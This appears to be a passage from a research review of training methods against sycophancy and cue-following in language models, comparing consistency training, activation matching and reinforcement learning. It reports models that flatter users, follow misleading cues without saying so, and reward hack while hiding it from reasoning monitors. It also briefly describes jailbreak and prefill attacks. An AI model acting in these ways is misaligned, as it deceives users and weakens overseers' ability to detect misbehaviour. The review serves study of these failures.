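Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. PPO, an older algorithm, compares rewards with a second network's estimates, which *BiasGRPO* describes as a possible source of instability. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of responses and so cannot explore new ones.

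Wang and colleagues used groups of eight responses and set γ₁ to 0.5 and γ₂ to 0.3. Suppose the cue is wrong, three responses give the right answer and five follow the cue, all in the required format. Each right response gets a reward of 1.6 and each of the others gets −0.4, so the average is 0.35. Subtracting the average gives the right responses an advantage of 1.25 and the others −0.75. If all eight responses followed the cue, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that question.

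The training set had 4,637 questions on mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on 432 questions from other subjects, with the same kind of cue. The last column gives the share of answers that stayed the same when a misleading cue was added.

| Method | Clean prompt | Cue is right | Cue is wrong | Unchanged when cue is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No training** | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% | 63.6% |
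| **Instruction to resist cues** | 75.4% | 73.4% | 64.9% | 61.4% |
| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 82.0% | 85.2% | 80.5% | 68.8% |
| **Epistemic Independence Training** | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Accuracy under misleading cues rose by 13.2 points, from 70.1% to 83.3%. More than half of this gain reflects better answers in general, because accuracy on clean prompts also rose, by 7.4 points. The accuracy gap between clean prompts and those with misleading cues fell from 6.9 points to 1.1.

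Before training, Qwen3-4B may have done badly on clean prompts for reasons unrelated to knowledge, since the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored higher on them, at 84.3%. Qwen3-4B may have failed more often to finish with a readable answer, which the format reward would correct.

Under misleading cues, supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came within three points of Epistemic Independence Training, a gap that could be due to chance with 432 questions. On 246 validation questions from the training subjects, supervised fine-tuning did better, at 72.4% to 68.7%. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage in how many answers stayed the same, and in the smaller model, where supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy on clean prompts from 84.3% to 52.1%, about the level of guessing.

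Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model the wording of its examples but not how to do the reasoning in them, which may explain why the two methods differ. In a sample of 50 responses per method, 89% of responses after supervised fine-tuning contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% included a worked calculation or derivation, compared with 91% after Epistemic Independence Training.

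Larger models without special training did not resist the cue as well. When the cue was wrong, Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 75.2%. Group DRO, which treated prompts with and without the cue as separate groups, brought Qwen3-4B to 78.6%. Invariant risk minimisation, which treated them as separate environments, brought it to 80.3%.

### Does the best policy ignore the cue?

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under their reward has to ignore the cue entirely. The values they chose do not support this. Leaving out the format reward, a model can earn the following:

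| | Follows the cue | Opposes the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue is right** | 1 | −γ₂ = −0.3 |
| **Cue is wrong** | −γ₁ = −0.5 | 1 + γ₁ = 1.5 |

When the model has no idea which answer is right, the cue is right half the time. Following the cue then earns an average reward of (1 − γ₁)/2 = 0.25, opposing it earns (1 + γ₁ − γ₂)/2 = 0.60, and picking at random earns 0.425. The best policy on such questions is therefore to choose the option that the cue does not support.

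The same incentive applies when the model is only slightly unsure. If its own reasoning gives the cued option a probability p of being right, following the cue earns more only when

p + γ₂p > (1 − p)(1 + 2γ₁),

which means p > 2/3.3, or about 61%. A model that is 55% sure of an answer would earn more by abandoning it because most people supposedly agree. The threshold is 50%, as it should be, only if γ₂ = 2γ₁. With γ₁ at 0.5, γ₂ would have to be 1.0 instead of 0.3.

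With balanced data, the cue doesn't help a model find the right answer, but the independence term lets the model use the cue to earn more reward. *Treat Bias as Noise*, the ICML 2026 version of the paper, describes the aim as teaching models that cues are unreliable, rather than teaching them to follow or reject cues, but the published reward gives models a small incentive to reject them.

After training, Qwen3-4B was still more accurate when the cue was right (91.9%) than when it was wrong (83.3%), so it probably still leaned towards the cue rather than against it. The incentive to oppose the cue matters only on questions where the model is unsure, and it may have helped to offset the model's original tendency to follow the crowd. Training on harder questions would leave the model unsure more often and could make it lean against the cue.

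Removing the independence term is not an obvious fix, because without it 65.8% of answers stayed the same under misleading cues, close to the untrained model's 63.6%. A reward for accuracy alone would be neutral towards the cue, but it made no noticeable difference in the researchers' test. Replacing the balanced data with data in which every cue was wrong was worse. It raised the share of answers that stayed the same under misleading cues to 84.2%, but lowered the share under correct cues from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to reject whatever the crowd supported. Setting γ₂ to twice γ₁ would keep a strong penalty for following a wrong cue and remove the incentive to oppose the cue when the model is unsure.

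## Training for the same answer with and without the cue

Epistemic Independence Training rewards correct answers, so it needs questions with known answers. *Consistency training* doesn't, because it uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as the target and trains the model to respond the same way when the cue is present.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* writes the general objective as the average of

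d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂)),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the prompt x, f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures the difference. For sycophancy, τ₁ might leave a question as it is and τ₂ might add "I think the answer is B". The developer can then require the model to write the same words in both cases, or to compute the same activations. The measure of difference depends on that choice. Squared distance makes sense for activations, for example, but not for words.

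A model could reduce this objective to zero by responding to every prompt in the same way. The methods in use avoid this by recording what the original model does on the clean prompt and training only its behaviour on the cued prompt to match. The objective doesn't measure whether the clean answer is right, so a model that gets a clean question wrong learns to get the cued version wrong too. Bad behaviour that is already consistent can also become worse.

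### Bias-augmented consistency training

The best-known method is *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which Chua and colleagues developed on GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question without any cue, and the developer records its reasoning and answer.
2. The developer adds a cue that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the recorded response to the cued prompt.

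If the recorded response consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σₜ ln π(yₜ | cued prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the next token. In one example, GPT-3.5 first reasoned that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants. When a cue pointed to a different option, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. BCT trains the model to give the first argument in both cases.

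This training doesn't require anyone to judge the model's reasoning, which is useful when bad reasoning is hard to fault. Chua and colleagues read responses to questions from MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and found that 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses followed a cue and supported the answer with coherent reasoning. After BCT, this fell to 15.1%.

The cue points to a random option so that it carries no information about the target response. Suppose a model gets 60% of clean four-option questions right, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the cue always pointed to a wrong option, that option would be the target only 13% of the time, compared with an average of 29% for each of the others. The model could then lower its loss by avoiding whatever the user suggests. With a random cue, the cued option is the target 25% of the time, like any other.

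Extra training without cues can also weaken a cue's effect, so Chua and colleagues compared BCT with their control model, which had trained on the same amount of text. They tested both on questions from datasets not used in training. When the cue was a user's suggested answer, as in training, the biased reasoning rate was 23% before training, 16% in the control and 3% after BCT. About a third of the 20-point fall therefore came from the extra training, and the other 13 points came from pairing clean responses with cued prompts.

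The training set contained 10,000 of these pairs, half of them with written reasoning. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, which appeared at different places in the prompt. Another 10,000 examples paired ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses, to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

Accuracy on clean questions fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, but it also fell in the control, to 61.1%, so the cues did not cause the drop. On tasks where the instructions require the model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had become a little too ready to disregard what users write.

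BCT cannot directly target a cue that can't be removed from the prompt. For instance, models tend to favour options in certain positions, but a multiple-choice question always lists its options in some order.

### Matching activations instead of words

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, with and without the cue. They began with *activation patching*, a test that requires no training. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean question and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the same question with a user's wrong suggestion added, and replaced the activations at every layer and every position in the prompt with the recorded ones. The model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time with patching and 49% without it. Patching a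 single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

The 86% is about as high as this score can go. Gemma 2 2B gets 61% of clean MMLU questions right, so if its errors are spread evenly, it picks any particular wrong option 13% of the time without a cue. Overwriting everything the model computed from the prompt is almost the same as giving it the clean prompt. The test therefore indicates how much matching activations could help, but not whether training can achieve it.

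*Activation consistency training* (ACT) tries to build the effect of patching into the model's weights. Its loss is the average, over all layers ℓ and all matching positions t, of

‖h_θ,t,ℓ(cued prompt) − h_θ₀,t,ℓ(clean prompt)‖².

Here h stands for the activations after layer ℓ, θ for the weights being trained and θ₀ for the original weights. The clean activations are fixed targets. Unlike BCT, ACT uses only prompts, not responses.

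The matching positions are those in the longest ending that the two prompts share. If a user names a favourite option before asking a multiple-choice question, the shared ending is the whole question with its options. The words of the cue have no counterpart in the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues found that training on all positions made the model's behaviour diverge, while training on the shared ending was more stable. The method is weaker when the cue comes late, because few tokens follow it. If the cue is the last thing the user writes, only the marker that ends every prompt is left to match.

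After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided wrong suggestions 64% of the time, so training achieved less than half of the gain from patching.

BCT and ACT seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the activations on clean and cued prompts less alike, even as the responses became more alike. ACT made the activations more alike but hardly reduced BCT's loss.

### Sycophancy and stale training data

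Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested both methods on larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning turned off. They compared both with two alternatives. One was DPO, which raised the probability of the model's response to the clean prompt and lowered that of its response to the cued prompt. The other was supervised fine-tuning on responses that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written for Chua and colleagues. "Resists" is the share of MMLU questions on which the model did not pick the wrong answer the user suggested.

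| Training | Gemma 3 27B: resists | Gemma 3 27B: clean accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| **BCT** | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| **ACT** | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| **DPO** | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| **Older model's responses** | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |

On Gemma 3 27B, BCT and ACT did about equally well and did not lower accuracy. Their gains on Gemini were small. Gemini would resist suggestions about 97% of the time if they had no effect and its errors were spread evenly. BCT closed less than a third of the gap to that rate, and ACT closed much less. DPO made Gemini more sycophantic, possibly because Gemini already answered most cued prompts correctly, so DPO often pushed it away from a good response.

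In these experiments, the user always suggested a wrong answer, in both training and testing. Training therefore gave the models an incentive to avoid the suggested answer, which Chua and colleagues remove by using random cues. The test could not show whether the models had learned to avoid the suggestion or to ignore it.

The 24-point fall in Gemini's accuracy after training on GPT-3.5's responses is an example of what Irpan and colleagues call *capability staleness*, where training a model to imitate a weaker one can make it weaker too. They also describe *specification staleness*, where old responses follow guidelines the developer has since changed. A company that decides its model should refuse requests in a friendlier tone would have to rewrite a fixed set of refusals. With consistency training, it can change how the model responds to clean prompts and regenerate the targets.

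The evidence for capability staleness is weaker when the older model is only one generation behind. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash against jailbreaks using stale responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. It then scored 84.9% on MMLU, compared with 85.4% after BCT, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 was much older and came from a different company, so differences in style may also have contributed to the damage.

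### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a fictional scenario, so that a model answers it instead of refusing. Consistency training can treat the wrapping as a cue and the plain request as the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused in plain form and answered in wrapped form, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. Without this filter, BCT would also have trained the model to answer wrapped versions of any request it already answered in plain form.

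They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, XSTest and part of WildJailbreak. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | ClearHarm: attacks that succeed | WildguardTest: attacks that succeed | XSTest: harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
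| **None** | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| **BCT** | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| **ACT** | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| **DPO** | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| **Older model's responses** | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks on ClearHarm, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests from WildJailbreak. It also answered fewer harmless requests on XSTest, though that result is less certain because the set has only 86 prompts. Every training target was a refusal, which may explain the excess refusals. A model can fit such data by refusing anything written in the style of a jailbreak, which makes the style a spurious cue for refusal.

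Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful responses to the training data, which is standard practice, would fix the excess refusals. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation. Some other BCT settings caused fewer excess refusals but improved safety less.

ACT prevented far fewer attacks on Gemini, but Gemini still answered most harmless requests. Combining ACT with BCT gave about the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's part of the loss was too small to matter. ACT had done much better on an older model, Gemma 2 27B, so its weakness on Gemini is not inherent to the method. On Gemma, it reduced successful attacks on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 13.5% without increasing refusals of harmless requests.

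Training on the older model's responses was a reasonable compromise here. It stopped somewhat fewer attacks than BCT but kept the answer rate on WildJailbreak 14 points higher. On Gemma 3 4B, it stopped far more attacks than BCT, letting through 3.9% of those on ClearHarm, compared with 33.7% for BCT.

In a post about the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it gave the strongest defence and simplifies training. It is also easier to adopt, since it needs only ordinary fine-tuning and no access to activations.

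### Matching attention patterns and MLP states

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. *Attention* lets each token draw on earlier tokens through several *heads*, each of which gives those tokens weights that sum to 1. A small network called the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) develops a consistency method for each part.

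*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) compares where each head looks when it processes the tokens that the clean and cued prompts share. If P and Q are the two sets of weights and M is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

averaged over heads, tokens and layers. It is zero when the weights are identical and can never exceed ln 2, which keeps training stable.

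*MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) compares the clean and cued activations inside the MLP. Its loss is 1 minus their cosine similarity. Training changes only the attention weights, not the MLP's, so attention has to learn to pass the MLP the same input with and without the cue.

Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The last column shows the models' average rate of biased reasoning on MMLU questions that include a wrong suggestion.

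| Method | What has to match | Measure of difference | Biased reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No training** | – | – | 35.0% |
| **BCT** | Words of the response | Cross-entropy | 32.3% |
| **ACT** | Activations after each layer | Squared distance | 0.4% |
| **AttCT** | Attention weights | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 2.7% |
| **MLPCT** | Activations inside the MLP | Cosine distance | 3.5% |

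The methods that work on internal states almost eliminated the effect of the suggestion, while BCT barely reduced it. This result for BCT contradicts the earlier ones, even on the same model, Gemma 3 4B. Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT each removed a little under half of that model's excess sycophancy, by the same rough estimate as for Gemini, whereas Gautam and colleagues report that ACT removed all of it and BCT removed none. Differences this large probably come from the training settings and the wording of the cues.

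Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared the methods more fairly by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with each method, after choosing a suitable learning rate for each. They left out MLPCT but included Imran and colleagues' rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model pick the cued option equally often with and without the cue. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama, rate matching removed nearly all of the effect and BCT removed the least. No method that trains on fixed targets was best on both models.

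Whether training targets words or internal states matters more for other failures. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply to a harmful request. A language model processes text from left to right, so these words cannot affect the activations or attention weights in the prompt before them. ACT and AttCT therefore had nothing to correct there, and they left the attack about as effective as before in Llama 3.1 8B. BCT can train the model's predictions for the reply, and it reduced the extra compliance caused by the attack from 52% to zero.

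Gautam and colleagues also studied conversations in which a user rejects every answer. After 20 rejections on open-ended requests, 62% of Gemma 3 27B's responses read as highly distressed. BCT reduced this share to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to 85–90%. Most of such a conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the internal methods have little to match.

Based on these results, Gautam and colleagues recommend BCT for failures that develop over a whole response or conversation, and internal matching for failures that come from text wrapped around a question. The evidence for internal matching is weaker for jailbreaks than for sycophancy. AttCT reduced successful attacks on ClearHarm from 49% to 24% in Gemma 3 27B, but raised them from 6% to 27% in Qwen3-4B. MLPCT did not help on average.

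### Training on responses to the cued prompt

BCT always trains on responses that start well, because the model wrote them without the cue, so it never teaches the model how to continue once it has begun to argue for the cued option. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with responses that the model writes during training.

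In *on-policy consistency training* (OPCT), the current model responds to the cued prompt. A frozen copy of the original model receives the clean prompt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that response. For token yₜ, the difference is

δₜ = ln π(yₜ | cued prompt, earlier tokens) − ln π₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens).

If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the original would have given it 0.2, δ is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training reduces the average δ, so it discourages tokens that the model would have been unlikely to write without the cue.

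Han and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on MMLU questions that included a suggested wrong answer. On average, the models chose the suggested answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Most of that 8.1% were ordinary errors, since the biased reasoning rate after OPCT was 1% to 3%.

BCT and OPCT differed more in their side effects. BCT against sycophancy lowered the scores of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while OPCT kept them within about 7 points of the original. After BCT against jailbreaks, the same model had single-digit accuracy on all three tests and refused many more harmless requests than it did after OPCT. These losses are far larger than the one to two points that GPT-3.5 lost in Chua and colleagues' experiment, so BCT's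 side effects vary greatly between models and set-ups.

OPCT requires more computation because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. Like BCT, it also depends on a clean prompt that leads to good behaviour.

### When the suggestion is right, or comes last

Consistency training also makes a model less likely to accept correct suggestions from users. Gupta and colleagues took questions that their models got wrong without a cue and added either the correct answer or a different wrong one as a suggestion. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion on more than half of the questions. All four methods greatly reduced this. The reductions for correct and wrong suggestions differed by at most 7 points, and were usually slightly larger for correct ones.

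This follows from the objective, which is lowest when the cue has no effect. In the training data for Gemma, 239 cues named the right answer, but in 144 of these cases the model had answered differently without the cue, so BCT trained it to reject a correct suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also tried BCT targets that depended on whether the cue was right. This mostly weakened the model's resistance to wrong suggestions without making it better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

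The position of the cue also mattered. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. When they moved the cue to the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its effect. This is probably because the model processes text from left to right. When the cue comes first, the model can learn to keep it from influencing how it represents the question. A cue at the end can't influence that representation, so it affects the answer through a route that the training did not cover.

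In experiments on the models' internals, a few attention heads carried the cue's influence to the answer, while ACT and AttCT mostly changed earlier layers. Gupta and colleagues corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training by resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt. The methods had reduced how much of the cue's influence reached the heads, but the heads still passed on whatever reached them.

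## When consistent answers hide the cue's influence or make bad behaviour permanent

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal a cue's influence only if the model mentions the cue, and models often do not. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions with no added cue. When asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations, models sometimes said "yes" both times and gave a plausible argument for each. The rate reached 13% in one commercial model but was only 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, with extended reasoning. Some consistency training also trains the model not to mention the cue, which makes the chain of thought less informative.

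### Why copying a clean response discourages mentions

The target in BCT is the model's clean response, which never mentions the cue because the model wrote it for a prompt without one. Suppose a model begins 30% of its responses to cued prompts with a remark like "The user thinks the answer is B, but I should check". No target response begins this way, so the remark adds at least −ln 0.7 = 0.36 to the average loss. Training lowers the loss by making the remark rarer, even if the remark helped the model to resist the cue.

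Training probably discourages mentioning the cue on more examples than it discourages following it. If a cue changes the answer on 20 of 100 questions, training teaches the model to answer differently only on those 20. On the other 80, the answer is already the same, so training mostly changes the wording, including any mention of the cue. OPCT, the on-policy method of Han and colleagues, should have the same problem, because the original model would be very unlikely to mention an opinion that the clean prompt does not contain.

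Imran and colleagues use the term *obfuscation* for cases where a model stops mentioning a cue but still follows it. They measure it with what can be called the *mention rate*:

mention rate = (answers that switched towards the cue and mention it) / (answers that switched towards the cue).

A response mentions the cue if any of its text would not make sense without the cue. If 40 answers switch towards the cue and 24 of those responses mention it, the mention rate is 60%. The rate leaves out answers that did not switch because a model that has stopped following a cue may also mention it less often, which would be harmless.

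Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option. The prompt attributed the argument to someone else and asked the model not to let it bias the answer. They then tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam with this cue and five others. BCT made both models less likely to switch towards the trained cue. Among the answers that still switched, it also substantially lowered the share that mentioned the cue, both for the trained cue and on average for the other five. A control model, trained to match its responses to two copies of the clean prompt, mentioned the cue about as often as the original, so the drop comes from pairing clean responses with cued prompts.

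Random switches could account for part of this drop. The two models got only 11% to 13% of the clean questions right before training, so they must often have been guessing, and some guesses land on the cued option by chance. A model would probably not mention a cue that did not influence it. Suppose 10 of the 40 switches in the example were random and came without a mention, and BCT leaves those 10 unchanged but reduces the other 30 to 5, of which 4 mention the cue. The mention rate falls from 60% to 4/15, or 27%, although the model still mentions the cue in 80% of the cases where it had an effect. This explanation works less well for gpt-oss-20b on the five untrained cues, where the mention rate fell even though BCT left the average switching rate about the same.

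The definition of a mention is also generous. Imran and colleagues point out that it counts indirect references, which someone reading the reasoning without knowing about the cue could easily miss.

### Rewarding matched rates instead of matched words

*Rate matching consistency training* applies pressure only to the behaviour that should stay the same, which here is how often the model picks the cued option. For each question, the model writes many responses to the clean prompt and equally many to the cued prompt. A program then computes the share of each set that picks the cued option, p_clean and p_cued. Each response i to the cued prompt earns

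rᵢ = −(p_cued − p_clean) · (Tᵢ − p_cued),

where Tᵢ is 1 if the response picks the cued option and 0 if it does not. Responses to the clean prompt earn nothing and only supply the target.

Suppose the model picks the cued option in 40% of its responses with the cue and 5% without it. With the cue, a response that picks the cued option gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × (−0.40) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then makes the other responses more likely. When the rate with the cue falls to 10%, the rewards shrink to −0.045 and +0.005, and at 5% they are zero.

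If the cued rate falls below 5%, the signs reverse and the model gets more reward for picking the cued option. The method therefore gives no lasting incentive to oppose the cue, unlike the published reward for Epistemic Independence Training. It also compares rates separately for each question, so opposite effects on different questions cannot cancel out.

Rate matching rewards a response equally whether it discusses the misleading argument before rejecting it or rejects it silently. In the experiment, it did not significantly lower the mention rate for any of the five untrained cues in either model, and it raised the average rate in gpt-oss-20b. It reduced switching towards the trained cue less than BCT did, but on average it reduced switching towards the other five at least as much.

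On the trained cue, however, gpt-oss-20b's mention rate fell significantly even after rate matching. Imran and colleagues suggest that a reward cannot separate two properties that nearly always occur together. If almost every response that picks the cued option discusses the argument, and almost no other response does, penalising the choice also penalises the discussion. Random switches may again explain part of the drop.

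Rewarding only final answers does not guarantee honest reasoning. Imran and colleagues cite research in which such rewards still changed the chain of thought, because a model can carry a habit over from its answers to its reasoning. Reasoning that looks acceptable can also make an acceptable answer more likely, and so earn reward indirectly. Imran and colleagues propose an extra reward for mentioning a detected cue, which could help only with cues that a person or program can detect.

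Rate matching needs less data than BCT but more computation. Preliminary tests suggested that BCT needs at least 2,000 examples to reduce switching significantly, while rate matching did so with 64 questions. But for rate matching, the model wrote 128 responses to each version of each question, or 16,384 in total. BCT used 4,096 training examples, half of them ordinary instructions.

The method can also work without a clean prompt, since the target can be the average rate over several versions of a question. That could help with a cue that can't be removed, such as the order of the options. A developer could present the options in several orders and train the model to pick each answer at its average rate across those orders. Imran and colleagues used only the version with a clean prompt in their experiments.

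### An accidental penalty at Google

A training run at Google gives more direct evidence that a penalty can hide behaviour. The penalty was for *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

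According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words related to hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

These percentages imply a large rise in hidden hacks. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number without a mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number with one fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted hacking-related words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half rather than risen.

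In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa use this case to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. BCT needs the same caution because its loss covers every word of the response, though it does not single out the reasoning.

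### Models that already misbehave without the cue

A model that flatters every user, whatever they write, has a switch rate of zero. Tests that compare clean and cued prompts cannot detect this kind of behaviour, and consistency training has no reason to remove it. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when the model is already misbehaving before the training starts. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways:

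- **Reward hacking:** the model learned tricks such as writing code that works only for known test cases, or choosing a lenient grader.
- **Emergent misalignment:** the model trained on bad advice, such as risky financial tips.
- **Sycophancy:** the model trained on users who had always found the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers, and then confirmed wrong answers too.
- **A spurious correlation:** the model trained on the ambiance reviews.

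They then applied seven consistency methods. In five of these, the model generates its own new training responses. One method keeps the most probable of three responses, for example, another keeps answers that agree across formats, and another has the model revise its own draft. The other two methods were BCT and ACT, which matches activations. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, and how many of 20 runs reduced it:

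| Misbehaviour | BCT: change | BCT: runs reduced | ACT: change | ACT: runs reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | −48.5 | 19 | −55.2 | 20 |
| **Emergent misalignment** | −17.5 | 19 | −17.2 | 19 |
| **Spurious correlation** | −13.2 | 14 | +9.5 | 6 |
| **Sycophancy** | +10.0 | 7 | +18.8 | 2 |

BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of its 20 runs, so its average rise of 10 points could be due to chance. ACT's rise is much less likely to be, since only 2 of its runs reduced sycophancy. The opposite results for the spurious correlation could also be due to chance, because 14 and 6 runs out of 20 are equally far from an even split. Across all methods, about half the runs reduced reliance on "ambiance", as one would expect if a model's own responses contain the shortcut and nothing in training marks it as wrong.

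The methods that generate new responses had weaker effects in the same directions. For example, revising drafts lowered emergent misalignment by 5.3 points and raised sycophancy by 7.8.

### Why some misbehaviour fades and some grows

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies from one response to the next and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Their sycophantic models followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When two Llama models of different sizes responded to the same prompts, their responses diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect support for the idea, because it compares two models rather than one model's behaviour across different versions of a prompt.

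They also examined whether choosing among responses was the cause. Suppose half of a model's responses are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest. The best of three is then sycophantic unless all three are honest, so the rate rises from 50% to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. If scores are unrelated to sycophancy, the rate stays at 50%. For most combinations of method and misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour differed by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring responses, so choosing among them should have had little effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, two methods still reduced reward hacking by 17 and 22 points when only one response was generated.

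Africa and Mani ran a control in which the model trained on its own single response to each prompt, with no scoring, selection or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, emergent misalignment by 0.8 and sycophancy by 0.7. They conclude that training on self-generated text weakens the unstable kinds of misbehaviour, while scoring and selection increase sycophancy.

The control supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. A fall of 7 points is far short of the roughly 50 points that BCT and ACT achieved, and a fall of 0.8 is hardly an effect. In addition, the comparison concerned the five methods that generate new responses. BCT and ACT do not choose among responses, so selection cannot explain why sycophancy rose after ACT.

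Africa and Mani's explanation for BCT and ACT is that the sycophantic models often misbehaved on the clean prompt too. Suppose an ordinary model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time when the user states it and 2% of the time otherwise. Training the model to match its clean behaviour pulls the 30% down towards 2%. If another model's rates are 60% with the user's statement and 80% without it, the same training pulls the 60% up towards 80%.

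It is less clear how this applies to their own example, where the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and the cued prompt adds the user's wrong answer of 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with. Perhaps a model trained only on responses that confirm and praise the user's answer does the same even when the user has not proposed one.

### How this fits with the earlier successes

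Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with the same two methods, but they started from ordinary models, which usually respond well to clean prompts. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused in plain form. Training a model to copy its behaviour on clean prompts helps when that behaviour is good, so Africa and Mani's results do not contradict theirs.

A comparison of Llama models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, supports the same conclusion. Africa and Mani first trained both kinds to be sycophantic. Consistency training then raised sycophancy by a further 19.8 points on average in the raw models and lowered it by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning seems to have kept the models from getting worse, but consistency training did not undo the sycophancy they already had.

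The source of the training responses also matters, and a stronger model is not necessarily a better source. When Africa and Mani replaced a quarter or half of the responses for a reward-hacking Llama 3.1 8B with ones from the original instruction-tuned 8B model, reward hacking fell further. Responses from the 70B model made the training less effective.

The pattern may also change with model size. In the 70B models, the methods that generate new responses eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which they had reduced in smaller models. Each condition was run only once, so the evidence is weak, but it counts against assuming that consistency training reliably removes reward hacking.

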